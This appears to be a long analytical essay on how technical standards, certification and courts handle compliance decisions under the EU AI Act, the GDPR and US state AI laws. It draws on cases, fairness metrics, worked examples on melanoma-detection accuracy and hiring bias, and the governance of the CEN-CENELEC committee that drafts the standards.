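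A certificate is therefore evidence of compliance but doesn't create a presumption of it. The pharmacy can use it to help show that its security and design measures are appropriate, and an authority has to consider it when setting a fine. A cloud company can also use one to reassure customers, who must choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate does not have this status, because it covers an organisation's management system, while certification under Article 42 covers processing operations.

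The GDPR began to apply in 2018, but the first certification schemes did not arrive until 2022, when Luxembourg's authority introduced a national scheme and the EDPB approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy. The GDPR requires the EDPB to keep a public register of the schemes, but not to count the certificates issued under them. The number of schemes is a poor measure of how much they are used, since one might have thousands of customers and another none.

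### Statutory defences in Texas and Colorado

Some US states offer companies a defence for following a recognised framework. Tennessee does so in its privacy act, and Texas does so for AI in *H.B. No. 149* (Texas Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and overrides local rules on AI. The Texas law applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes a product that its residents use, or develops or deploys AI there.

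Lawyers disagree about whether complying with a framework is enough to qualify for the defence. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, as sufficient by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the defence as also requiring the company to discover its own violation through a risk review.

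The difference matters if the state's attorney general finds the violation first, because only the broader reading still protects the company. The narrower reading fits the statute better, because the statute makes the framework a condition on the company's internal review, which is one of several ways to discover a violation. Either way, a court may have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a framework that sets few measurable requirements.

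The defence also has limited effect on fairness. The Texas law prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Rejected applicants can still sue an employer under federal law, where the Texas defence does not apply.

Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, went further by letting companies base their risk management programmes on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators replaced the act before its duties took effect, so no body of cases shows how courts would have treated the defence.

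The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The new law gives companies no credit for following a framework. It also adds another phrase for them to interpret, since it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for the Colorado defence will not get that defence, though it may still find the standard useful with customers.

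### What companies expect to pay

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, from a company with five employees to one with about 4,000. They included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviewees expected substantial costs:

| Company | Expected cost of complying with the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI providers, including small start-ups | About €100,000 a year for dedicated staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time |
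| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |

For a company with 20 employees, €100,000 a year is €5,000 per employee. For one with 4,000, it is €25 per employee, although a large company would probably have more systems to check. Companies that already followed rules for medical devices were more confident than those in previously unregulated fields.

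Time was another concern. Most interviewees thought a single standard typically takes 12 months to implement, while the summary in the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* gives 6 to 12 months. CEN and CENELEC were working on about 35 documents for the AI Act. Kilian and colleagues recommended postponing the high-risk rules, and legislators did so the following year.

These figures are forecasts, because the companies gave them before any standard under the Act was finished. The sample was also small and not random. Kilian runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of an industry association, so he has an interest in both demand for testing and lighter rules. Most importantly for Kaplow's calculation, the figures show what companies expect to spend on the AI Act, not what a standard would save them. To estimate the saving, researchers would also need the cost of proving conformity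 without standards. That route requires legal memoranda and technical expert opinions, which Kilian and colleagues call costly without giving a figure.

The interviews show more clearly which decisions companies find hard. Many companies did not know what evidence an assessor would accept, especially on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document its development process but was unsure which methods it could use to validate the system's performance. Under a process requirement, it would have more to document but still would not know which validation methods it could use.

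Kilian and colleagues expect providers of lower-risk systems to follow the high-risk standards even though the law does not require it, to reassure customers and limit their own liability. A standard can therefore increase the number of assessments even if it makes each one cheaper.

### Whether auditors agree

Drawing on their experience with the EU's medical device rules, several interviewees feared that certification would be slow and inconsistent. No published study seems to compare how different assessors judged the same AI system under the same harmonised standard. The city and state reviews of New York's hiring audit law reached sharply different conclusions, but public bodies conducted them, and they involved no harmonised standard.

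Research on factories suggests that the choice of auditor affects an audit's results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training, when they had visited the factory before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

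Payment made a large difference in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, when 59% actually were. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

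The Gujarat auditors had a numerical limit and a meter, but most of them reported the wrong result when the plant paid them. An assessor judging whether a provider's bias limit is justified has more room to be generous. Under the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system can normally choose any notified body. Notified bodies must be independent, and national authorities supervise them. This should help, but random rechecks like those in Gujarat would be a more direct safeguard.

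### Decisions removed and decisions moved

Standards reduce case-by-case decisions only where the text contains the answer. Elsewhere, they change who makes the decision:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| May two devices of the same model share a factory-set password? | The committee has decided: no |
| How long must a device wait between password attempts? | The manufacturer |
| Must the test plan for an AI system include measurable limits? | The committee has decided: yes |
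| How large a gap between men and women is acceptable? | The provider |
| Is the provider's reason for that limit convincing? | The provider, unless an authority or outside assessor examines it |
| Is the employer's preference for continuous employment justified? | A court, if someone sues |

The committee settled the questions about shared passwords and measurable limits for everyone, as a shared specification would have done in the speed limit experiment. It left companies to decide the length of the delay and the size of the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed experts involved in the AI Act standards and similarly concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions behind the essential requirements.

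Moving a decision from a judge to the provider can still be an improvement. The provider knows its product better and can act before anyone suffers harm. If the standard also requires the provider to record its reasons, an authority can review them faster than it could reconstruct them.

A court usually publishes its reasoning, so the next employer can learn from it. But a provider of hiring software chooses the limit, checks its own compliance and keeps the reasoning in its technical documentation, so the next provider has to choose a limit without it.

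This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose €12,000 of the €20,000 cost of a decision is spent choosing and defending a limit, and the standard leaves that work to the provider. The standard then saves only €8,000 per decision, and the break-even point rises from 250 decisions to 625, before counting any errors. Market surveillance authorities could restore some of the savings by publishing anonymised examples of limits they had accepted or rejected, with their reasons.

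## Legal judgements that resist specification

Standards leave some questions open only because the work is unfinished. For example, a committee could set a minimum delay between password attempts if its members agreed on one. Other questions would remain however long the committee met. A legal word may cover cases that nobody can list in advance, or the law may require someone to weigh one interest against another. The answer may also depend on facts that appear only once people use the product, and some choices that look technical are really about whose interests matter more.

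### Words that no list can exhaust

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car is less clear. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this "open texture", meaning that a general term has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A longer definition does not remove the fringe, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts. Legislators also have no settled aim for a case they never imagined, so whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to choose between the children's fun and the other visitors' peace.

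The GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data has the same problem. An engineer might implement it by marking the database fields for health, religion and sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online, including the name of the person's partner. The Court held that such a name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so the extra protection applied. The engineer's list would have missed that field, and even if the engineer adds it, other fields, such as a photograph or a favourite bar, might also reveal sensitive information.

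Technical terms also have borderline cases. For example, if a parent unlocks a baby monitor with a spoken phrase, a committee would have to decide whether the phrase counts as a password.

Open texture means that no specification is complete, but this is a weak argument against writing one, because most cases are clear. Two cameras that leave the factory with the same password break the rule on any reading. A committee can also revise its text after an awkward case, provided somebody has the authority to decide that case in the meantime.

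### Why privacy law cannot be hard-coded

Koops and Leenes (2014), in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, asked what the draft GDPR's duty of privacy by design would mean for online businesses. They rejected the most ambitious reading, in which developers would write the legal requirements into their software so that it could not break them. They thought it would be more productive to encourage the right attitude among the people who build and run systems.

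The developer of a hospital database can make it refuse any request for a patient's record that doesn't state a purpose. But a nurse who is curious about her neighbour can select "treatment" and open the record. If the developer also locks staff out of records from other wards, the software may block a doctor who comes from another ward to help in an emergency. Whether someone needed to see the record depends on what was happening in the hospital, and much of that is never recorded in the database.

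Software cannot guarantee compliance with the GDPR as a whole, but it can enforce particular duties, such as deleting a recording after 30 days or keeping a new profile private. A road toll box that calculates the bill inside the car gives stronger protection, because the operator never receives most of the data it could misuse.

Bygrave's *Data protection by design and by default* attributes part of the difficulty to the wording of Article 25, which gives engineers too little clarity about methods and too little incentive to use them. Legislators could correct those faults without turning the GDPR into code.

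Koops and Leenes were writing about rules that a programmer spells out in advance. A current language model could compare the nurse's request with the patient's chart and flag it as odd without needing a list of suspicious cases. That would catch some misuse that a menu misses. The model might also flag the doctor in the emergency, and someone would then have to hear the doctor's explanation.

### Keeping built-in rules open to challenge

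The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt accepts that designers will build legal rules into technology, provided people can contest the result. *Legal Protection by Design* (Hildebrandt, 2020) contrasts two approaches. In "legal by design", programmers turn a law into something like a decision tree, as if they could foresee every case. In "legal protection by design", they also build in the checks and balances of the rule of law. She is also wary of systems that learn from data, because they could tailor the law to each person and make it less predictable.

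The condition matters more at scale because software can apply the same mistake to everyone at once, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule harms only the people whose files they handle. Hildebrandt's *Code-driven Law* cites a 2019 report that a faulty algorithm had stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people in Sweden.

COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, holds that people can only challenge a system effectively if someone can test it, and suggests, for example, requiring open-source software. The underlying reason, according to COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, is that law works through argument and not through logic or statistics alone. On this view, a program's output is at most a proposed answer until the people it affects have had a chance to dispute it.

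A standard can include part of this condition. For hiring software, it could require the system to show the recruiter the main reasons for a rejection, let the recruiter reverse it, and record both. A tester could check these features in an afternoon, but no script can check whether the recruiter takes an applicant's objection seriously.

Hildebrandt's argument is about what makes a built-in rule legitimate. It does not show that building rules in is a mistake, and it matters more for some rules than for others. The owner of a baby monitor that will not run on a shared factory password cannot contest that rule, but few owners would want to. The chance to contest matters more when a system stops someone's income, because that person may have a right to the money.

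### Weighing one interest against another

A judge may agree with everyone about the meaning of the words and still have a decision to make. An employer can justify indirect discrimination only if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. In the earlier example of hiring software that prefers continuous employment, the shortlist of 280 included 88 women with that preference and 106 without it. Suppose the preference also reduces the share of recruits who leave within a year from 20% to 18%. Measurements help with some parts of the legal test more than others:

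| Question | What measurement can contribute |
|---|---|
| Is the aim legitimate? | Very little |
| Does the preference help to achieve it? | The fall from 20% to 18% |
| Would something less harmful work as well? | The departure rate under an alternative, such as asking applicants about their plans |
| Is the benefit worth the harm? | The size of each, but no exchange rate between them |

The data don't determine whether a departure rate two percentage points lower can justify 18 fewer women on the shortlist, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

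Sometimes legislators, rather than judges, strike the balance, and they do so in advance for a whole category of products. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains the exception as the result of weighing harm to fundamental rights against the purpose of the system.

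Deciding in advance makes rules rigid. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats a criticism that classifying systems by intended use may fix the balance beforehand, which can make the rules too strict in some circumstances and too lenient in others.

### How EU courts decide discrimination cases

An applicant must show that a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage before the employer has to justify it. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) found that EU and national courts decide largely case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to use and how large the disadvantage must be. They call this approach "contextual equality".

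The choice of comparison group alone can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women see a job advertisement, and 400 men and 200 women apply. Of the applicants, 100 men and 80 women are qualified. The software shortlists 20 men and 12 women, all of them qualified.

| Comparison group | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the advertisement | 2% | 1.2% | 0.60 |
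| All applicants | 5% | 6% | 1.20 |
| Qualified applicants | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |

EU law has no general formula for choosing a row. The Court of Justice starts from the people whom the disputed rule can affect. For instance, it rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. It is much harder to say how far the rule reaches with an online advertisement.

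Courts also vary in the evidence they want. When a German state favoured job applicants who had done military service, the Court of Justice needed no statistics, since only men had to serve. In *Bilka*, a company that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme pointed out that women made up 72% of the staff and received 81.3% of the pensions, but the Court looked only at the group that the rule excluded.

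The required size of the disadvantage is the hardest part to turn into a test. Judges usually write that a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. Figures appear in only a few cases:

| Case | Figures | Enough to suggest discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| *Schönheit* | Women were 87.9% of part-time workers | Yes |
| *Gerster* | Women were 87% of part-time workers | Yes |
| *Moreno* | Women were at least 80% of those affected | Yes |
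| *Nolte* (opinion of the Court's adviser) | Women were 60% of those affected | Probably not |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition | Not on these figures alone |

These figures do not form a scale, because most of them describe who was in the disadvantaged group, while those in *Seymour-Smith* compare the proportions of men and women who had the two years' employment required to claim unfair dismissal. The Court added that a smaller gap might be enough if it lasted a long time. When the case returned to the United Kingdom, the House of Lords found in 2000 that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

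Wachter and colleagues show that no program can calculate the legal answer under present EU law, because the law fixes neither the groups to compare nor the threshold. Legislators could change that by setting a threshold, as US agencies did for enforcement with the four-fifths rule. Wachter and colleagues defend the courts' flexibility as intentional and desirable, but they also find the same courts inconsistent over time. Context does not explain all of this variation, and the inconsistency does not help employers who want to obey the law.

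### The evidence courts need

Wachter and colleagues also argue that courts need more measurement. People often notice human discrimination because a manager makes a remark or a height limit obviously excludes more women. An applicant rejected by software may see neither the rule nor the other applicants, so she may not know she has reason to complain. Wachter and colleagues want developers to produce a standard set of statistics as an early warning and leave the verdict to the courts.

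They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of successful applicants with its share of unsuccessful ones, after accounting for something that might explain the difference. Their example uses well-known admissions figures from six departments at the University of California, Berkeley, where women made up 32% of admitted applicants and 46% of rejected ones. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After weighting for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, so the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

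The result depends on which explanation the analyst accounts for. A court might accept the choice of department as an explanation. But if the provider of hiring software compared only applicants with equally continuous careers, the gap between men and women could also disappear, because the comparison would leave out the practice that the court should examine. Wachter and colleagues leave both the choice of explanation and the threshold to judges and regulators.

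Judges have had reasons to be wary of statistics. One adviser to the Court of Justice feared a "battle of numbers" that would favour whichever side could produce more convincing figures. A common measure should reduce that advantage, because both sides would start from the same table of statistics.

### Acceptable risk to fundamental rights

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a similar weighing from the provider of a high-risk system. After the provider has taken its safety measures, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it also covers harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

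CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public enquiry draft of standard prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its process covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it has separate clauses on setting criteria for individual risks and for total risk.

According to its contents list, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has an annex on the scope and strength of different rights and how to assess interference with them. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance and adds no requirements.

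The draft may still change. The enquiry in Lithuania ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026), and DIN took comments on a German and English edition until 11 November.

The approach comes from product safety. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), a risk management standard, also requires manufacturers to set criteria but does not specify the levels. This approach is easier to defend in medicine, where a manufacturer can often compare a device with existing treatments and the patient who takes the risk usually receives the benefit. With hiring software, the employer saves time while the applicant bears the risk of a wrongful rejection. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attribute the main difficulties to the type of risk involved.

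An "objective" criterion can hide a serious harm. Suppose a provider scores severity from 1 to 100, multiplies it by probability and accepts any result up to 0.2:

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing interview invitation | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wrongful rejection | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Both risks are acceptable under this criterion, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the 100 people wrongly rejected out of 100,000 applicants might be all the blind applicants, because the software mishandles forms completed with a screen reader. For them, the probability of wrongful rejection is 1 and the risk is 100, which is 500 times the limit.

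Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who control the method for assessing risk choose one that makes their system look safer. They argue that the Act implies giving severity priority over probability when combining the two, which would make it harder to offset a grave harm with a low average probability. A standard could also require providers to calculate the risk separately for each affected group. That would expose the problem in the example without setting an acceptable level of risk for every product.

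Official guidance could narrow the choice further. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written during the negotiations on the Act, called for guidance from regulators, more stakeholder involvement, and room to consider costs and benefits. However, Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the material the Commission had issued. Guidance would not bind the courts, but worked examples would show providers what an authority was likely to accept.

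For now, providers have to decide for themselves what residual risk is acceptable, even when they use tools that should help them. For example, the checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?"

### Value choices behind an accuracy figure

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which sounds more technical than acceptable risk. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that this requirement involves value judgements at four points: choosing the metrics, balancing them, choosing the data to measure them on, and setting the pass mark. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

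Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. A program that never reports melanoma is right 99% of the time, so the plain share of correct answers is a poor guide. Two common alternatives are:

- Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of healthy people correctly cleared.
- The F1 score, which combines recall (the share of melanomas found) and precision (the share of flagged people who really have melanoma): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

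These invented results show how the two can disagree:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy people | 990 | 99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 79.5% |
| F1 score | 15% | 46% |

System A is better on balanced accuracy and System B on F1, and a developer could defend either metric. System A finds 30 more melanomas but raises 891 more false alarms, so it is preferable only if missing a melanoma is at least about 30 times as bad as a false alarm (891/30 is 29.7). Whether it is that bad is a value judgement that cannot be settled by arithmetic, as is the choice of epsilon. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such factor is controversial, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

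If the pass mark is human performance, it is also unclear whether the software should match the average dermatologist or the best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces specialist check-ups for high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists. A lower level may be enough if the software only adds a check to ordinary visits to a general practitioner.

Measurement can still rule out inferior products. A System C that found 90 melanomas with 500 false alarms would beat System A however one weighed missed melanomas against false alarms. Measurement can also show exactly what the remaining disagreement is about.

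A standard for a particular sector could settle more of that disagreement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the planned documents on computer vision and language will settle it. Those documents concern techniques, and a test method for computer vision has to suit software that reads number plates as well as software that examines moles. A committee on melanoma software could set a minimum share of cancers that the software must detect and a common set of test images, but it would then be making the value choice for every hospital that relied on the standard.

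### Facts that appear only in use

Agreement on values still doesn't settle which product is better. Suppose a health service decides that one missed melanoma is as bad as ten false alarms. It considers using the software for general screening, where 1% of people have melanoma, and in a specialist clinic, where 10% do. If both systems keep the same error rates, the total harm per 10,000 people, counted in false alarms, is:

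| | System A | System B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General screening | 10 × 10 + 990 = 1,090 | 40 × 10 + 99 = 499 | B |
| Specialist clinic | 100 × 10 + 900 = 1,900 | 400 × 10 + 90 = 4,090 | A |

The developer may not know where a customer will use the software, and a standards committee won't know either. The software's error rates can also change if a clinic's patients have different skin tones from the people in the tests, or if its camera differs from the one tested.

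Nannini and colleagues examined AI agents whose behaviour drifts after release as they use tools and accumulate memory. They concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

Drafters can deal with unknown facts more easily than with unsettled values, because they can write conditional requirements. A standard could require the clinic to estimate how common melanoma is among its patients before choosing a setting, and to suspend the software if it misses more than 15 of the last 100 confirmed cases. The draft risk standard already has clauses on collecting and reviewing information after a product goes on sale.

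Such a clause works only if someone finds the cases the software misses. Patients it clears may not see a dermatologist until much later, so the clinic would have to re-examine a random sample of them.

### Disclosure as a remedy

In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) propose that standards specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the use can decide hard value questions. The standards would neither answer these questions nor leave them quietly to the provider.

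Under this approach, the provider of the melanoma software would publish the missed cancers and false alarms for each skin tone and age group, together with its reasons for the pass mark. A hospital with few dermatologists might choose System B, and one with more capacity might choose System A. Hospitals could not make that choice from a single F1 score of 46%, which is why Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting metrics separately.

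The AI Act already requires some of this information. The technical documentation must list the accuracy metrics, justify them and give the accuracy for specific groups. But that documentation is for authorities and assessors, not the public.

Requiring reasons for a choice makes carelessness easier to spot, but it cannot make the choice fair. Disclosure is also most useful to people who can act on it. A hospital can compare products, but it might pick System B simply because that system leads to fewer expensive referrals. Its patients usually get whichever product it bought, and job applicants cannot choose the employer's software.

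Courts can correct such choices, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Published figures would make it easier to bring a case. But courts do not always explain their own value judgements either. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compared fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and found that value assumptions often remain implicit in both. The next developer would learn very little from a ruling that merely declared System B's accuracy "appropriate". A drafter could write a requirement if the court explained how many false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more melanoma.

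## Who writes the standards, who can read them and who answers for them

If a committee set the minimum share of melanomas that software must detect, it would be deciding how much risk patients have to accept. Legislators vote on such choices in public, and judges publish their reasons. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the AI Act standards, meets in private, and outsiders cannot look up whom its members work for. Yet its texts become part of EU law when the Commission cites them.

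### The members of JTC 21

National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards. A German engineer joins through DIN, for example, and a French one through AFNOR. Experts in the working groups give their own views, while national delegations present their country's position. Each national body decides that position in a "mirror committee" of interested companies, authorities and other organisations.

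This structure favours organisations with staff in many countries. A multinational with ten European offices can join ten mirror committees, while a disability charity with one office can usually join only one.

EU law tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described what they do in JTC 21 and gave their average annual grants, which have to cover standards work in every field, from toys to lifts:

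| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and works on several drafts | €366,000 |

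These organisations can join technical discussions, propose wording and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. Leading a working group still gives SBS some influence, because the leader runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. But many of the companies that will have to comply are small businesses, so SBS's interests may differ from those of a rejected job applicant.

Other civil society groups take part, including the children's rights group 5Rights, Algorithm Audit and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. According to the Commission, the four funded organisations still struggle with a long, costly process and too few people who understand standardisation. They also complain that their counterparts take part unevenly at national level, which weakens them in Brussels.

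### How the national bodies vote

Uneven national participation matters because only national bodies vote at the public enquiry and on the final text. A draft passes if at least 55% of the members voting approve it and the countries approving it have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count.

The population rule gives large countries a lot of weight. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have about 40% of the EU's population, so if only the 27 EU members voted, these four could block a draft that the other 23 supported. A trade union that wants a stricter bias standard therefore has to persuade several large national bodies, whose mirror committees may consist mainly of companies.

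National bodies can vote a draft down, as happened to the quality management draft at its public enquiry. Under the exceptional measures of October 2025, however, CEN-CENELEC can publish some of the delayed drafts without the second vote, which leaves national bodies one chance to reject the text instead of two.

### Two counts of the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of a sample of 143 experts came from companies or consultancies. Another 23 came from academia (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%), according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the findings.

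Two months later, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that more than half of the experts come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independent.

The apparent contradiction between the two counts may be partly due to their different categories. A self-employed consultant who advises three technology companies could call herself independent, while the Observatory could count her as a consultant. The people who answered a questionnaire about diversity may also differ from those who ignored it. Outsiders cannot check either explanation, because the results are on an internal platform and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

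In their contribution to the inquiry, CEN and CENELEC addressed publicity rather than the balance of interests. They pointed to the committee's website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said this was more than was customary for other standards.

The Commission also defended a strong role for industry. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, and they are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include many industry engineers when the committee designs a test of logging, but a weaker one when it decides which biases a provider has to examine, because the companies that supply the expertise would also bear the cost of strict requirements.

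Neither count measures influence. One expert who drafts the first version of a clause may matter more than ten who attend the meetings and say little. To study this, researchers would need to know who proposed each change and whom that person worked for, but the committee's rules keep this information inside the committee. Under its code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said something, or that person's affiliation, without consent unless the official minutes include it.

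### *James Elliott Construction*

Harmonised standards got their present legal status from a dispute over a building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, laid crushed rock from the supplier Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued under an Irish law that requires goods to be of merchantable quality.

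A European standard covered this kind of rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice what role the standard played. In 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. It reasoned that although a private organisation had written the text, it had done so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference.

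The Court held that the presumption linked to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the builder's contract. For the same reason, a company that follows an AI standard could still lose a contract case against a customer.

The ruling also applies to EN 18286, the cited AI standard on quality management. If a provider and an authority disagree about what one of its clauses requires, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, and the answer will apply throughout the EU. The Court's interpretation now overrides that of the committee that wrote the clause. The Court did not have to decide whether it could also annul a defective standard.

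### *Public.Resource.Org* and the price of reading the law

If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, tested this argument by asking the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which hold the copyright and sell the texts. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

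The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to the law. A parent may want to know what tests a chemistry set has passed, and a small toymaker needs to know what the law requires before it can comply.

The ruling applies to requests under the EU's law on access to documents. Anyone who wants a cited standard can ask the Commission for a copy, but the Commission does not have to print every standard in the Official Journal. Receiving a copy does not give someone the right to republish it. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright, although its Advocate General had argued that in principle they cannot.

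The national standards bodies have good reason to worry about free access to harmonised standards, since they pay for part of their work by selling documents. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of these national members. If the standards are free, someone else will have to pay for the committees' staff. Taxpayers could cover this, or companies could pay more to take part, but higher fees would drive away the organisations that already struggle with the cost.

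Free access is a larger problem for the international bodies, ISO and IEC, because many European standards reproduce their texts. A copy the Commission releases for free competes with a document they sell worldwide. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the General Court over its disclosure of harmonised standards that contain their material.

Free access to a European AI standard's requirements depends largely on how the standard uses international work. For example, the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, works alongside the international ISO/IEC 24970. A start-up could get the European standard free once it is cited and still have to buy the international one, unless a court decided that the public interest in free access covers both.

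### Reading a standard while it can still change

The right of access arises only when the European Commission cites a standard. The Commission argues that before then, a draft has no legal effects and is not part of EU law, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to it or to the minutes of the meetings that produced it. It also says it must protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which releasing the drafts and minutes would harm.

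This reading of the ruling is plausible, but it gives the public the strongest right to read the text when it is too late to change it. EN 18286 became available on these terms on 14 October 2026, three months after the national bodies approved it.

The public enquiry partly fills the gap. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, Napolitano (2026) reports that the enquiry on prEN 18283, the draft on bias, opened in October 2026, and urges people to think about what fairness should mean while the text can still change. She notes that in 2025 equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both found Facebook's system for delivering job adverts discriminatory. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a striking gender gap in who saw the adverts.

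Organisations with this experience could ask whether the tests in the draft would have detected Facebook's problem. A test of who gets an interview would miss it, because people who never see an advert do not apply. But commenters in an enquiry see only the result of the committee's work, not whether the experts considered and rejected a test of who sees adverts, or why.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

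While preparing its report, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission whether there was a risk in letting private organisations write standards on fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) accepted that this might appear to be a new challenge. It also wrote that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for how the organisations produce it.

In May 2025 the Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who cannot issue binding orders to EU institutions.

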